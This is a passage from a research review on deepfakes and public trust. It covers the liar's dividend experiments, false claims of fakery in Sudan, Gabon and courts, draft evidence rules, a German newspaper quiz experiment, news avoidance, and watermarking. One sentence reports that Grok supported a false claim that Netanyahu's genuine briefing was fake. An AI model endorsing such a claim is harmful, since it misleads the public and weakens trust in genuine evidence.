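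If fakes were an important cause of falling trust, trust should have fallen faster once convincing generators became common. But wars, bitter elections or changes in where people get their news could also explain a faster fall. A stable trend would not rule out damage from fakes, since better journalism or a calmer political climate could have offset it.

Comparing people who have seen many fakes with people who have seen few would not reliably show whether fakes cause distrust. Researchers usually have to rely on people's own reports of what they have seen, and distrustful people probably mistake more genuine material for AI. They would then report seeing more fakes even if fakes had no effect on them. A better comparison would use random or accidental differences in exposure, such as a platform introducing AI video in some regions before others.

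The trend may also differ between countries for reasons that experiments in wealthy democracies would miss. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), which concerns Sudan, notes that there is little research on how the public responds to deepfakes in fragile states, where trust in institutions is limited and propaganda is widespread. People there might have less trust to lose, or fewer reliable sources to turn to.

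### Why short experiments cannot show lasting erosion

Experiments on deepfakes can establish causes, but most measure trust within minutes of exposure, so they can't show whether losses accumulate. Suppose that one reminder about deepfakes each week lowers a person's trust by 1 point on a 100-point scale, and that a share s of any loss survives until the next week. Measured right after each reminder, the total loss eventually levels off at 1/(1 − s) points, which is 1 point if nothing survives, 2 if half survives, and 20 if 95 percent survives. An experiment that tested the person right after the first reminder would find a loss of 1 point in every case.

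There is little evidence on how much of the effect lasts. Hoes and colleagues contacted their American participants again after a week and found no remaining effects. If the effects of deepfake warnings fade the same way, an occasional warning should do no lasting damage. But a follow-up survey can easily miss a small remaining effect, and someone who hears about deepfakes every day never gets a week to recover. People might also get used to the warnings, so that each one has less effect than the last.

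Short experiments can also miss damage that has already happened. Most people in any control group have probably heard about deepfakes, so the experiment measures only the effect of one more reminder. Tulin and colleagues suggest that years of warnings may explain why even their control group leaned slightly towards calling headlines false, although the lean was small enough to be chance. To test for a lasting loss of trust, researchers would need to vary what people see in their feeds for months, then measure how they judge genuine recordings long after they saw the last fake.

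## Does calling genuine evidence fake work?

Warnings about deepfakes can make people doubt genuine recordings even when nobody gains from it. Chesney and Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for cases where someone benefits from that doubt. A politician caught on a real recording gains by calling it fake only if she ends up better off than if she had said nothing, apologised or simply denied the story. Researchers have compared false claims of fakery with all three alternatives, and the size of the gain depends heavily on which one they used for comparison.

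### Five experiments on political scandals

Most of the experimental evidence comes from *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), which reports five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults, run between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real incident in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. None of the four was still in office or running for it. Most participants read about the incident, while some in two of the experiments watched the video. The researchers then showed some participants an invented reply in which the politician falsely claimed that the story or video was fake.

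The false claims followed two strategies. One sowed uncertainty by suggesting that nobody can tell what is true any more, much as the Syrian president Bashar al-Assad dismissed a human rights report by saying "You can forge anything these days". The other rallied supporters by blaming political opponents. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician, and the researchers combined the answers into one score. The table shows how much each false claim raised that score compared with silence, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary).

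| Date | Form of the evidence | Sowing uncertainty | Rallying supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Text | +0.19 | +0.15 |
| February 2021 | Video | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| November 2022 | Text | +0.24 | +0.21 |
| November 2022 | Video | No clear effect | +0.14 |

The gains against text are fairly large for a single short statement. In February 2021, 44 percent of readers who saw no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who saw a false claim of fakery. Two further text-only experiments gave similar results, and seven of the eight text comparisons across the four experiments showed a gain. Rallying raised support by 0.28 standard deviations in the politician's own party and by 0.17 in the opposing party. But the typical member of the opposing party moved only from strongly disagreeing to disagreeing that they would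 support the politician, which would probably win few votes.

Calling a video a deepfake mostly failed. Schiff and colleagues had expected a smaller gain for video than for text, because people tend to think video is harder to fake. Their wording may also have widened the gap, because the politician only denied that the text story was true but asserted that someone had made a deepfake of the video, the more demanding claim.

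Denials worked against video only once, in the later experiment. By then, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22 to 8 percent, so the result fits Chesney and Citron's prediction that denials become more plausible as awareness grows. Schiff and colleagues raise the same possibility in a Brookings article. But the later experiment also used a different survey company and took place just after the midterm elections, when party loyalties may have been stronger. Even the later experiment took place before convincing AI video was cheap to make, so the failures against video may be out of date.

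### Does the gain come from AI?

Politicians have always been able to deny a story without mentioning fakes, so Schiff and colleagues tested whether mentioning them adds anything. In their October 2021 experiment, 2,996 people read about a politician's scandal, and the politician either apologised, denied the story plainly or claimed that it was misinformation. Support was 0.10 standard deviations higher after the claim of misinformation than after the apology, but only 0.06 higher than after the plain denial, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

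Much of the liar's dividend may come from denial itself, which politicians used long before AI, rather than from synthetic media. Alternatively, Schiff and colleagues note, plain denials may work better now because people know how much false material is around. Their experiment can't separate the two explanations. Researchers could do so better by warning a random half of participants about deepfakes before the politician's reply, then measuring whether the warning made a denial more effective.

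It is also unclear how the false claims worked. In the fifth experiment, 44 percent of readers who saw no reply believed the politician had made the remark, compared with 35 or 36 percent of those who saw a false claim of fakery. But three of the other experiments, which used a vaguer question, found no clear change in belief, though support usually rose. Some participants may have believed the story and still liked a politician who fought back against the press.

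The claims did not reduce trust in the media compared with silence. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a claim of misinformation than after an apology, but this may be because an apology confirms that the reporters were right. Only 23 to 33 percent of participants who saw no reply trusted the media, so trust had limited room to fall. The experiments also tested only a single claim, and hearing such claims for years could have a different effect.

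### Denying a real video

A smaller experiment found a much larger gain from calling a genuine video fake. In early 2024, Grohmann, Halle and Appel, in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, tested 182 people in Germany, most of them students, with an average age of about 30. Each watched a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their words in a speech, and imagined finding it on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read an invented statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised.

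Participants rated the politicians' leadership ability from 1 to 7. One politician averaged 4.39 after calling the video a deepfake and 2.97 after apologising, and the other averaged 4.07 and 3.01. Calling the video a deepfake beat apologising by roughly one standard deviation, about ten times the advantage that Schiff and colleagues found with text.

This result is hard to interpret because it compares the false claim with an apology. Someone who apologises for being drunk at work has confirmed the accusation, which should lower most people's opinion of their leadership. If a silent politician would have scored 4.2, calling the video a deepfake barely raised the score and apologising lowered it by more than a point. If a silent politician would have scored 3, the false claim raised the score by more than a point. The data fit either possibility, and Grohmann and colleagues suggest that future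 experiments include a politician who does not respond.

They chose an apology because they considered it the usual response to damning video before deepfakes. If deepfakes have led politicians to lie where they would once have apologised, an apology is the right comparison. But a politician who slurred a speech could also have said nothing, or blamed illness or exhaustion.

The false claim also made people more inclined to think the video was manipulated. On a scale from 1 ("not technically manipulated") to 7 ("technically manipulated"), with 4 meaning undecided, the average rating rose from 4.09 to 5.21 for one politician and from 3.32 to 4.12 for the other. Some of this gap could again be due to the apology, which told people that the video was real. According to the researchers' statistical model, the change in beliefs about the video accounted for only 0.20 of the 1.22-point difference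 in leadership ratings, so the apology could account for most of that difference.

The participants may also have been unusually easy to persuade. They had no party loyalties to either politician and mostly did not know the clips. Half of the videos that Schiff and colleagues used were somewhat familiar to their participants, which Grohmann and colleagues think could have made the earlier denials less effective. In Grohmann and colleagues' own experiment, trust in the media did not differ significantly between the two groups.

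A Dutch experiment did include people who saw no reply. Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, showed 788 adults a real video of Frans Timmermans, a senior European Union politician, calling for action on climate change. Some then read a bogus fact-check that either called the video a deepfake or said it contained inaccurate claims. Both versions lowered the video's credibility, and the effect was still present three days later. Participants found the deepfake accusation less believable than the milder one, yet it lowered credibility about as much. Support for the climate policy did not change.

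Hameleers and Marquart found the largest effects among people who considered climate change urgent, so the bogus fact-check did not work merely by telling sceptics what they wanted to hear. The results call for caution, though, because two comparison groups that had seen the same material gave significantly different ratings in the first round, which suggests that the groups differed by chance from the start. The accusation also came from an apparently neutral fact-checker, and people might be less willing to believe a politician with an obvious motive to lie.

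### Would a fact-check remove the gain?

These three sets of experiments measured opinions before anyone had corrected the false claim, whereas real politicians often face journalists who can show that a recording is genuine. The closest evidence, from the experiments on correcting fakes, is mixed. Fact-checks largely repaired the politician's reputation in the experiment the Social Science Research Council summarises, but not in the one Petrova describes.

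Correcting a false denial is a different task, because the fact-checker has to persuade people, including the politician's supporters, that something damaging is true. If some people support the politician without believing the denial, convincing them that the recording is real will not change their minds. But a fact-check would also reveal that the politician had lied, which some voters might consider worse than the original remark. Researchers could measure the effect of a fact-check fairly easily by adding one after the denial in Schiff and colleagues' design.

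If a bogus fact-check can discredit a real video, as the Dutch result suggests, people who want to deny a recording can copy the format that journalists use to defend it.

### Denials in politics

Public figures were calling genuine evidence fake before most people had heard of deepfakes. Schiff and colleagues mention two examples from 2017. The Spanish foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, described images of police violence in Catalonia as "fake photos", and Jim Fouts, an American mayor, called tapes of him insulting women and Black people "phony" although experts had confirmed they were authentic.

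It is usually hard to tell whether such a denial worked, because nobody knows what would have happened without it. Some of the better evidence comes from Sudan. In June 2023, someone leaked a recording of a politician, Mubarak Ardol, and two other men making controversial remarks about the country's 2018 revolution. In July, Ardol claimed that it was AI-generated, but investigators found it authentic. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* examines 105 of the most-liked replies to his statement on X. About 91 percent expressed distrust and 2 percent accepted his explanation.

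Many commenters argued that the recording was too complicated for AI to have made, with overlapping voices, private jokes and local slang. Others pointed to Ardol's reputation. The most-liked replies suggest that his denial failed badly, though they don't represent Sudanese opinion as a whole. The argument about overlapping voices will become less useful as voice generators improve, but a bad reputation will still make a denial harder to believe.

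A second Sudanese claim was much more successful. Sudan had been at war since April 2023, and supporters of the army claimed that Hemedti, the leader of the opposing paramilitary force, had been killed early in the fighting. They dismissed his later appearances as AI, a twin or a humanoid robot, although deepfake detection did not support the claim. The fact-checking organisation Beam Reports later surveyed people about the rumour. Of the 378 who had seen a video of Hemedti after hearing it, 53 percent believed the video was real and 47 percent distrusted it or were unsure. Ardol drew on this rumour in his own defence, writing that it was now easy to imitate anyone's voice, "even those who are deceased".

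The Hemedti rumour resembles the one about Netanyahu in March 2026, when his briefing and café video did not convince people who said he was dead. Hameleers and Marquart describe a similar case from March 2022, when supporters of Ukraine called a real video of Vladimir Putin a deepfake because his hand seemed to glitch near a microphone. In all three cases, the man in the video wanted people to believe it and his opponents had reason to hope it was fake. Ardol, by contrast, asked a hostile audience to believe something that helped him.

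This difference may explain why his denial failed and the others gained ground. It also fits Barari and colleagues' finding that partisans mistook real scandal videos of their own side for deepfakes. A false claim of fakery probably works best on people who already want a reason to reject the recording. That would limit how many people a guilty politician can persuade, but supporters' loyalty may matter most.

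The most serious consequences may have been in Gabon. President Ali Bongo had been out of public view for months when a video of him appeared, and soldiers attempted a coup in January 2019, which failed. *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* (2021) reports that the military believed the video was fake, though Bongo later confirmed it was real. Schiff and colleagues say more cautiously that the allegation helped spur the coup. Bongo's long absence had already given people reason to doubt that he was fit to govern, so the soldiers might have acted even without the video.

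### The deepfake defence in court

Lawyers have started to use similar arguments, and the National Center for State Courts' *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts* calls this the "deepfake defense". *The End of Reality?* (Kellner, 2025) lists several examples. In one, the family of a man who died when his Tesla crashed in self-driving mode sued the company, and Tesla's lawyers argued that a video of statements by its chief executive, Elon Musk, could be a deepfake. Their attempt to dismiss the video failed, according to the University of Colorado Boulder (2025).

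Guy Reffitt stood trial for taking a handgun to the US Capitol during the riot of 6 January 2021, and his lawyer also suggested that the prosecution's evidence could be a deepfake. A jury convicted him in March 2022. The court in *United States v. Doolin* admitted a video despite the same kind of objection, as did the Iowa courts in *State v. Amyda*.

Prosecutors in the Capitol cases had an unusually good answer to such claims because they had far more footage than most crimes leave. They combined video from security cameras, police body cameras, journalists and bystanders into synchronised timelines, according to ILTA, an association for legal technology professionals. For the footage to be fake, dozens of unconnected people would have had to produce matching fakes.

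These failures are encouraging, but they come from cases that went far enough for a court to consider the evidence. If a prosecutor drops a case because a video would be too hard to authenticate, the case leaves no ruling to count. The defence could also influence jurors without winning an argument about admissibility. A researcher at the University of Colorado Boulder fears that jurors will give real video little or no weight if lawyers keep attacking it.

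Fake evidence also seems rare in court so far. The National Center for State Courts knows of no confirmed case in which a lawyer knowingly submitted AI-generated evidence. However, a California court has rejected an AI-generated video presented as showing a real witness, and penalised its use.

### Can people or AI models tell real evidence from fake?

The deepfake defence would pose little threat if jurors could reliably recognise genuine evidence. *Can You Trust What You See?* tested this ability with the sort of images people submit in everyday disputes, such as photographs of damaged cars, spoiled food and receipts. The researchers collected 200 real photographs and had six image generators make a counterpart to each. They asked 136 people without forensic training to judge 20 images each, half of them real.

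Participants rejected 36 percent of the real photographs and accepted 35 percent of the fakes, excluding the few images they were unsure about. They rejected real receipts most often, calling 51 percent of them fake. They were more trusting of pictures of damaged electronics, rejecting 31 percent of the real ones and accepting 43 percent of the fakes. Looking longer did not seem to help. The fastest fifth of judgments were 72 percent correct and the slowest fifth 61 percent, probably because people spent more time on the harder images.

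Jurors would usually hear testimony and see other evidence, so these error rates don't show how often courts would misjudge a photograph. The task itself may also have made participants more suspicious, as in other detection experiments. Still, the result suggests that if a lawyer falsely calls a genuine photograph fake, jurors are unlikely to discover this just by inspecting it.

Four AI models made very different mistakes. Given all 1,400 images, none of them called a real photograph fake. But on average they caught only 44 percent of the fakes, and 6 percent of those from the most difficult generator, Gemini 3 Pro Image. Newer models have since come out and may do better.

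A model with this pattern would help expose fakes but not defend genuine evidence. Suppose a judge starts with a 70 percent probability that a photograph is real. If the model labels it real, the probability should rise to about 81 percent if fakes come equally from the six generators, but only to 71 percent if a forger would have used the one whose fakes are hardest to detect. An increase of one percentage point would do little to rebut a false claim that the photograph is fake. The models in this experiment would at least not have supported such a claim, whereas Grok supported one about Netanyahu's briefing.

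### Proposed rules for American courts

In US federal courts, a party offering a recording needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the recording is what the party claims. The committee that drafts the federal evidence rules has considered a stricter procedure for suspected deepfakes, called Rule 901(c). Under the draft, the challenger would first have to provide enough evidence to support a finding that AI had fabricated the recording. According to Mondaq, the offering party would then have to prove that the recording was more likely than not authentic.

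The draft addresses both kinds of harm. The first step would stop a lawyer from forcing an expensive dispute just by saying that deepfakes exist, and the second would make it harder to introduce a fake. But a poor defendant facing a convincing fake might not be able to afford the expert evidence needed to pass the first step.

The rule is not in force. As of May 2026, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules had prepared the text but not approved it, according to its *Meeting Agenda* (2026). In 2025 the committee decided to keep the draft ready in case problems arose, according to the UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*. It was probably in no hurry because it had seen so few cases. Testimony published by the U.S. Courts (2026) cites a committee memorandum from November 2025 that found no reported case discussing a deepfake offered as evidence.

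A separate proposal, Rule 707, covers evidence openly presented as machine output, such as an AI system's analysis. It would apply the reliability standards for expert witnesses even when no expert presents the evidence, as *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* explains. It would therefore do little about someone who passes off a fake recording as real or calls a real one fake. The committee received more than 70 written comments on Rule 707 and in May 2026 chose not to advance it. It then scheduled a symposium for October to consider whether either rule was necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*.

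Some lawyers think the existing rules are good enough because courts have long dealt with forged documents and doctored photographs (Starling Lab, 2026). Starling Lab suggests that judges could refuse to let a witness authenticate a video unless the witness was at the scene. This would keep out some fakes, but it could also exclude genuine footage from an anonymous bystander if nobody else who was there can testify.

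### War crimes evidence

The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for war crimes and other atrocities, often has to rely on such footage. Videos from social media were important to its 2017 arrest warrant for the Libyan commander Mahmoud al-Werfalli. By mid-2025, researchers studying trust in user-generated evidence had not seen anyone use the liar's dividend in proceedings over mass atrocities, according to the Academy of Social Sciences' *Assessing the Impact of Deepfakes on Trust in Evidence*. ICC judges have not yet ruled on a deepfake objection, but a recent paper considers how they should.

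*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (Dashti, 2026) argues that a claim of fakery can help an accused person even if the judges reject it. The claim may delay the trial, force the other side to pay for experts, make the evidence seem weaker and give the accused's supporters something to repeat in public. Schiff and colleagues' experiments measured only public opinion, so they could not detect most of these benefits.

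Dashti proposes a procedure with three stages:

1. The party offering a recording explains where it came from and how people collected and preserved it. More important recordings need a fuller explanation.
2. The party objecting gives a concrete reason for suspicion, such as an AI watermark or an inconsistency in the file's history. Saying that AI can make fakes is not enough, and neither is the mere absence of a signed provenance record.
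3. The judges then decide how much further checking is justified. They can order disclosure, hear experts, look for corroboration, give the recording less weight or exclude it.

The second stage is legally delicate because the ICC's founding treaty forbids making the accused disprove the prosecution's case. Dashti argues that his test respects this rule because the accused must give a reason for suspicion but need not prove that the recording is fake. If the reason is inadequate, the accused can still dispute how much weight the recording deserves. Judges should also not dismiss an objection as vague when the other side is withholding the original file.

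This threshold is lower than the one in the American draft, which demands evidence and not just a reason. That is fairer to defendants who have no experts, but it will probably let through more false claims. Dashti notes that messaging apps remove information about a file's origin, that reposting separates videos from their sources and that platforms delete footage before investigators can save it. Most genuine recordings from a war therefore have gaps in their history. His test would stop a lawyer who only says "it could be AI", but a well-prepared one could often point to a specific gap.

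### Who pays for checking?

Calling a recording fake takes almost no effort, while showing it is genuine can take a great deal of work. Dashti lists some of what it may require, including the original file or device, platform records, laboratory analysis and expert testimony. A prosecutor's office may have the resources for this, but a defence team, a local journalist or a small human rights group may not. Dashti gives no figures for the time or money involved. Abandoned investigations are even harder to measure, since they usually produce neither a judgment nor a published story.

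An example with invented numbers shows how false claims of fakery could cause genuine evidence to be lost. Suppose an investigator has 200 hours to prepare 100 genuine videos. A basic check takes one hour per video, and a full forensic examination takes another ten. If the other side must give specific reasons for doubting a video, and can do so for only ten, she has time to check all 100 and fully examine those ten. If a general claim that "videos can be faked" forces her to fully examine every video, she can finish only 18. She would have to drop the other 82 even if nobody believed that any particular one was fake.

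Newsrooms face a similar problem, especially in poorer countries. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* reports that Beam Reports, the only Sudanese organisation in Meta's fact-checking programme, relies on human checkers and that corrections reach far fewer people than the original material. Sudanese fact-checkers also need more detection software that works well in languages with little training data. They find X less cooperative than Meta or YouTube, and readers often accuse them of political bias. So even when fact-checkers establish that a video is genuine, they may not convince the people who called it fake.

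## Do people tire of checking and turn away from news?

Unlike professional fact-checkers, most people can stop checking recordings when it becomes tiresome. Researchers can test Ovadya's 2018 warning about reality apathy by measuring whether, as fakes spread, people check doubtful items less often, avoid the news more, or come to treat all sources as equally unreliable.

A rate of checking that falls over time, or is lower among people who happened to see more fakes, would be better evidence that fakes tire people out than a low rate alone. Most people may never have checked much. Records of visits and cancelled subscriptions measure news avoidance more reliably than surveys, because people who say they avoid the news may still read it every morning. If people are starting to treat all sources alike, the gap between their trust in a careful newspaper and their trust in an anonymous account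 should shrink, which would not happen if trust in both fell equally.

### The Süddeutsche Zeitung experiment

The best behavioural evidence comes from an experiment with readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a large German newspaper. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025) reports what happened when readers discovered how hard it is to recognise AI images. Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, 17,199 people took a short quiz at the newspaper's invitation. A random half saw three pairs of pictures and were asked which ones AI had generated. The other half saw similar pairs of real pictures and were asked which countries they showed. People got 28 percent of the AI questions right, barely better than guessing among the four possible answers, compared with 88 percent of the geography questions.

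Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) gave fuller results in slides with the same title. The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by about 0.3 standard deviations and lowered trust in all six news sources in the survey, including the newspaper that ran the quiz. The table shows average trust among people who took the geography quiz, and how much lower it was among those who took the AI quiz.

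| Source | Trust after geography quiz (out of 3) | Fall after AI quiz (points) | Fall (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Süddeutsche Zeitung* | 2.91 | 0.019 | 0.06 |
| ARD/ZDF (public broadcasters) | 2.80 | 0.023 | 0.05 |
| *Bild* (tabloid) | 0.82 | 0.049 | 0.06 |
| Instagram | 0.76 | 0.047 | 0.07 |
| TikTok | 0.26 | 0.020 | 0.04 |
| X | 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.06 |

The 2025 paper reports a fall in trust of 0.1 standard deviations and the slides report 0.05, but the two figures are compatible. The slides' figure describes a typical single source, while the paper's matches an index that averages all six sources and fell by 0.037 points. People differ less in their average rating than in their rating of any one source, so the index has a smaller standard deviation (0.397 points), and a similar fall in points is a larger fall in standard deviations (0.09).

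These results count against the idea that people start to treat all sources alike. The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* lost the least trust of the six, and its lead over *Bild* grew slightly.

Readers also visited the newspaper's site more. Campante and colleagues could track the browsing of about 6,000 participants, who normally made between four and five visits a day. In the three days after the quiz, the AI group's visits rose by 2.5 percent relative to the other group's. The effect then faded, and after the first five days it was too small to distinguish from zero.

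The effect on subscriptions lasted longer. After five months, the share of readers who still subscribed was about 1.1 percentage points higher in the AI group, so roughly a third fewer had cancelled. The 95% interval is wide, from about 0.3 to 2.1 points, and the estimate amounts to fewer than 40 extra subscribers in a group of about 3,000. The gap in subscriptions kept growing after the extra visits had stopped, which is a little odd. Some subscribers may have had to wait for a renewal date before they could cancel, so a small change in attitude in March could have affected cancellations only in summer. Chance could also explain part of the growth.

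Campante (2025) registered a plan for *AI Misinformation and Trust in News* before the experiment, and its public version lists browsing and subscriptions among the main outcomes. The researchers are therefore less likely to have picked these outcomes because the results looked good. But the plan does not specify how many days or months they would examine, which left them some choice over the period.

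In February 2026 the researchers surveyed a different sample of 1,683 people and found no effect of the quiz on concern or on trust in any source. The estimate for concern is precise enough to show that the original increase had not fully lasted. The estimates for trust are less informative because, for most sources, they can't rule out a fall as small as the original one. Almost everyone in this sample also gave the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* the top mark, for an average of 2.997 out of 3.

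### How an outlet can lose trust and gain readers

According to beSpacific's *Trusted news sites may benefit in an internet full of AI-generated fakes*, Campante expected a result like this because fakes make trustworthiness scarce and therefore valuable. In his and his colleagues' model, readers want accurate information, but every outlet makes errors, and the variance of those errors measures its unreliability. Generative AI adds the same amount, Δ, to the variance of every ordinary outlet. A trustworthy outlet can keep some fakes out, so its variance rises only by αΔ, where α is between 0 and 1.

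An example with invented numbers shows why α matters. Suppose a newspaper has an error variance of 1 and a rival social media feed has a variance of 4. A reader relies on each in proportion to its accuracy (one divided by the variance), the standard way to combine independent estimates. Now suppose fakes add 2 to the feed's variance.

| Situation | Newspaper's variance | Feed's variance | Reader's reliance on the newspaper |
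|---|---|---|---|
| Before fakes | 1 | 4 | 80% |
| Newspaper keeps out no fakes (α = 1) | 3 | 6 | 67% |
| Newspaper keeps out half the effect (α = 0.5) | 2 | 6 | 75% |
| Newspaper keeps out nine-tenths (α = 0.1) | 1.2 | 6 | 83% |

The newspaper becomes less accurate in all three cases with fakes, so the reader is right to trust it less. She relies on it more only in the last case, where its errors grow by a smaller proportion than the feed's. Being somewhat better than the feed at catching fakes is not enough to make her rely on it more, because the newspaper started with fewer errors and each added error is a larger proportional increase.

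Campante and colleagues also extend the model to let outlets choose how much to spend on keeping fakes out. Better outlets then spend more and can charge higher prices, while weaker ones have to cut theirs.

The model could also explain why, in a study by Adena and colleagues, readers who thought a news photograph was AI-generated were less interested in the outlet's newsletter. Those readers suspected the outlet's own picture, whereas the German quiz raised doubts about pictures in general. In the model, a reader who thinks a newspaper prints AI images believes its α is high, and so has little reason to turn to it for safety.

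The example leaves out the option of reading neither the newspaper nor the feed, which is the choice that matters most for the fatigue hypothesis. As both get worse, the reader might decide following the news is no longer worth her time, even if she knows the newspaper is better.

### Would other people react the same way?

The participants in the German experiment were some of the people least likely to give up on news. About 94 percent already subscribed to the newspaper, and they rated their trust in it near the top of the scale. About half were 60 or older. The quiz took them around four minutes, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of seeing fakes every day for years.

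The difference between heavy and light readers adds to this doubt. The quiz worried both groups equally, but heavy readers, who made more than 11 visits a day, increased their visits by about 2 percent. The estimated change for light readers, who visited about once every three days, was almost exactly zero. That estimate is imprecise and is consistent with a rise or fall of up to 20 percent, but it provides no evidence that worry brings less committed readers back.

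*A Beacon of Trustworthiness in a Sea of Disinformation* (Dobber, Hameleers and colleagues, 2025) tested the same idea on a broader public. In June 2023, 658 Dutch adults read either an article about older workers or one of five articles about generative AI. The researchers expected alarming coverage to make people unsure what was real and send them to journalists for verified information. The coverage did not noticeably increase uncertainty. Trust in journalism fell by 0.37 standard deviations among people who read an alarmist article and by 0.29 among those who read one about what society could lose. Neither group said they intended to use journalistic sources more.

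The Dutch study is good evidence that alarming stories about AI can lower trust in journalism among people who are not loyal subscribers, but much weaker evidence about whether they read more or less afterwards. Each group had only about 110 people, so the study could easily have missed a change in intentions of up to a quarter of a standard deviation. The increase in visits to the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* was far smaller, at about 0.02 standard deviations. Stated intentions may also be a poor guide to behaviour, since more of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* readers kept paying even though what they said they would pay did not change.

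*It's All Fake News* (Rasul, Oh and others, 2025) found a more worrying pattern in the United States. In an experiment with 637 people, believing that news in traditional or social media contained false information lowered intentions to get news from traditional media, social media and AI. This is closer to what the fatigue hypothesis predicts, since suspicion of one kind of source did not make people more inclined to use another. But this experiment also measured only intentions, and the false information did not have to involve synthetic media.

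*Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025) describes a much larger test that the German team ran in autumn 2025. The team randomly divided about 150,000 *Süddeutsche Zeitung* subscribers into three groups. One group received an article and quiz on recognising deepfake videos, another received an ordinary article, and the third received no email. The registry lists no results yet. The results should give a more precise estimate of the effect on visits and cancellations, but the participants are again people who already pay for a quality newspaper.

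### News avoidance

In the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism's 2026 survey of 48 countries and territories, 42 percent of people said they sometimes or often avoided the news, compared with about 29 percent in 2017. Interest in news has fallen by about 15 percentage points in five years. The institute's *Our podcast* (2026) describes avoidance as an attitude as much as a behaviour, so the avoidance figure may not match how much news people actually see.

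The timing gives little support to the idea that fakes drive news avoidance. Average avoidance did not rise between 2025 and 2026, even though video generators such as Veo 3 and Sora 2 came into wide use. It did rise sharply in Denmark and Norway, which the researchers tentatively attribute to the news stories of the time. They attribute the loss of interest in news partly to anxiety, disillusionment and competition from everything else on people's phones. Fakes may still have increased avoidance, since other changes could have offset their effect that year, but these surveys can't isolate it.

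The Reuters Institute figures also suggest that the public is dividing by interest in news. The share of "casual users", who have little interest in news and seldom follow it, has grown from 16 percent to about a quarter. The keenest group has shrunk to between 20 and 25 percent but remains as loyal and enthusiastic as before. Most subscribers in the German experiment probably belong to this keen group, so a newspaper could keep its best readers while losing casual ones.

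Worry about fakes and tiredness with news seem to have different effects. *Avoid or Authenticate?*, by Chan, Lee and Chen, analysed survey answers from 34,201 people in 16 countries. People who were more concerned about fake news were more likely to check what they read, while people who felt more worn out by news were more likely to avoid it. Concern was also more strongly linked to avoidance among those who were worn out. These are correlations from a single survey, but they offer a plausible explanation for the German result, since a four-minute quiz can worry readers without exhausting them. Years of exposure to fakes might both worry and exhaust them.

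### How much do people check?

Checking was rare in one of the few studies to record it in daily life. In *People rely on their existing political beliefs to identify election misinformation*, Park, Lee, McGuinness and colleagues (2026) followed 38 Australians in the week before the 2025 federal election. Each day the participants submitted items they considered misinformation and explained why, for a total of 254 items. They said they had consulted an authoritative source or someone they trusted in only 4 percent of their explanations. More often they relied on what they already knew (28 percent) or on signs of bias (22 percent). Asked what they did next, they said they searched for more information in 17 percent of cases and did nothing in 44 percent.

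This low rate of checking probably had little to do with synthetic media, since AI had generated only 2 percent of the items. Fatigue may not explain much of it either. Participants were most certain about the items that contradicted what they already knew, and someone who feels sure sees no need to check. They were often wrong, since a professional fact-checker who assessed 156 of the items found 37 percent true and only 10 percent false. Park and colleagues think information overload and burnout discourage checking, but their one-week diary can't show whether people used to check more.

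Interviews give a better sense of how fatigue feels, though not of how common it is. A woman quoted in *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026) said she often saw upsetting images and could not tell whether someone had edited them. She said, "I actually don't always have the head space to check those", and she knew of no tools that could help her. A simple tool might give her a way to check images without relieving her fatigue.

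Other people put plenty of effort into the wrong task. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* found that Sudanese commenters worked to fit disputed material to what they already believed, which is hard to call apathy. The people who studied the coffee in Netanyahu's café video were hardly apathetic either. The Sudanese study still recommends making checking easier, because the comments it examined don't rule out that the effort of checking plays a role.

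People may also lose less than it seems by giving up on close inspection, since at the error rates Xue and colleagues measured, they learn little from how a clip looks. They would lose more if they stopped looking up who published the clip or whether anyone else had filmed the same event. A useful study of fatigue would therefore record which kinds of checking people abandon. None of the studies here does that, and none follows the same people for months to see whether those who encounter more fakes check less. The evidence that people tire of checking is mostly anecdotes and measurements taken at a single point in time.

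### What people say in surveys

Company surveys can make the problem look more settled than it is. According to the Daily Tribune's *Deepfakes fueling ‘trust recession’* (2026), the security firm iProov found that 48 percent of 2,000 people in the United States and Britain now question "almost everything" they encounter online. iProov sells biometric identity checks, so it benefits from fear of deepfakes, and the same report promotes biometric logins. The answer is also ambiguous, because someone who questions everything may be checking more than before or may have stopped believing anything.

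A larger survey by the Vodafone Institute, a telecommunications company's think tank, asked 12,086 European voters how to protect democracy from AI fakes. They favoured traditional media, AI detectors and state regulation, and thought people's own media literacy would be less effective, according to heise online's *Europeans*. These voters apparently still distinguished traditional media from other sources. Preferring that someone else do the checking is reasonable for people who can't reliably recognise a fake, and doesn't by itself show fatigue.

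## What do watermarks and AI labels do to each harm?

Watermarks and AI labels shift some of the work of checking from viewers to the companies that run generators and platforms. If a picture is labeled as AI-made, viewers don't have to inspect it for signs of AI themselves. But the label appears only when several companies each do their part, and viewers often take it as a judgment of whether the story is true.

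### From the generator to the viewer

When ChatGPT generates a picture of, say, a flooded railway station, OpenAI adds two signals to the file, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). One is a signed C2PA record in the metadata, the descriptive data stored with the picture. The other is SynthID, a Google DeepMind watermark that OpenAI has added to its images since May 2026 and to its audio since July. An encoder hides the watermark in the content, and a matching decoder later checks for it (Rijo, *Explaining SynthID*, 2026).

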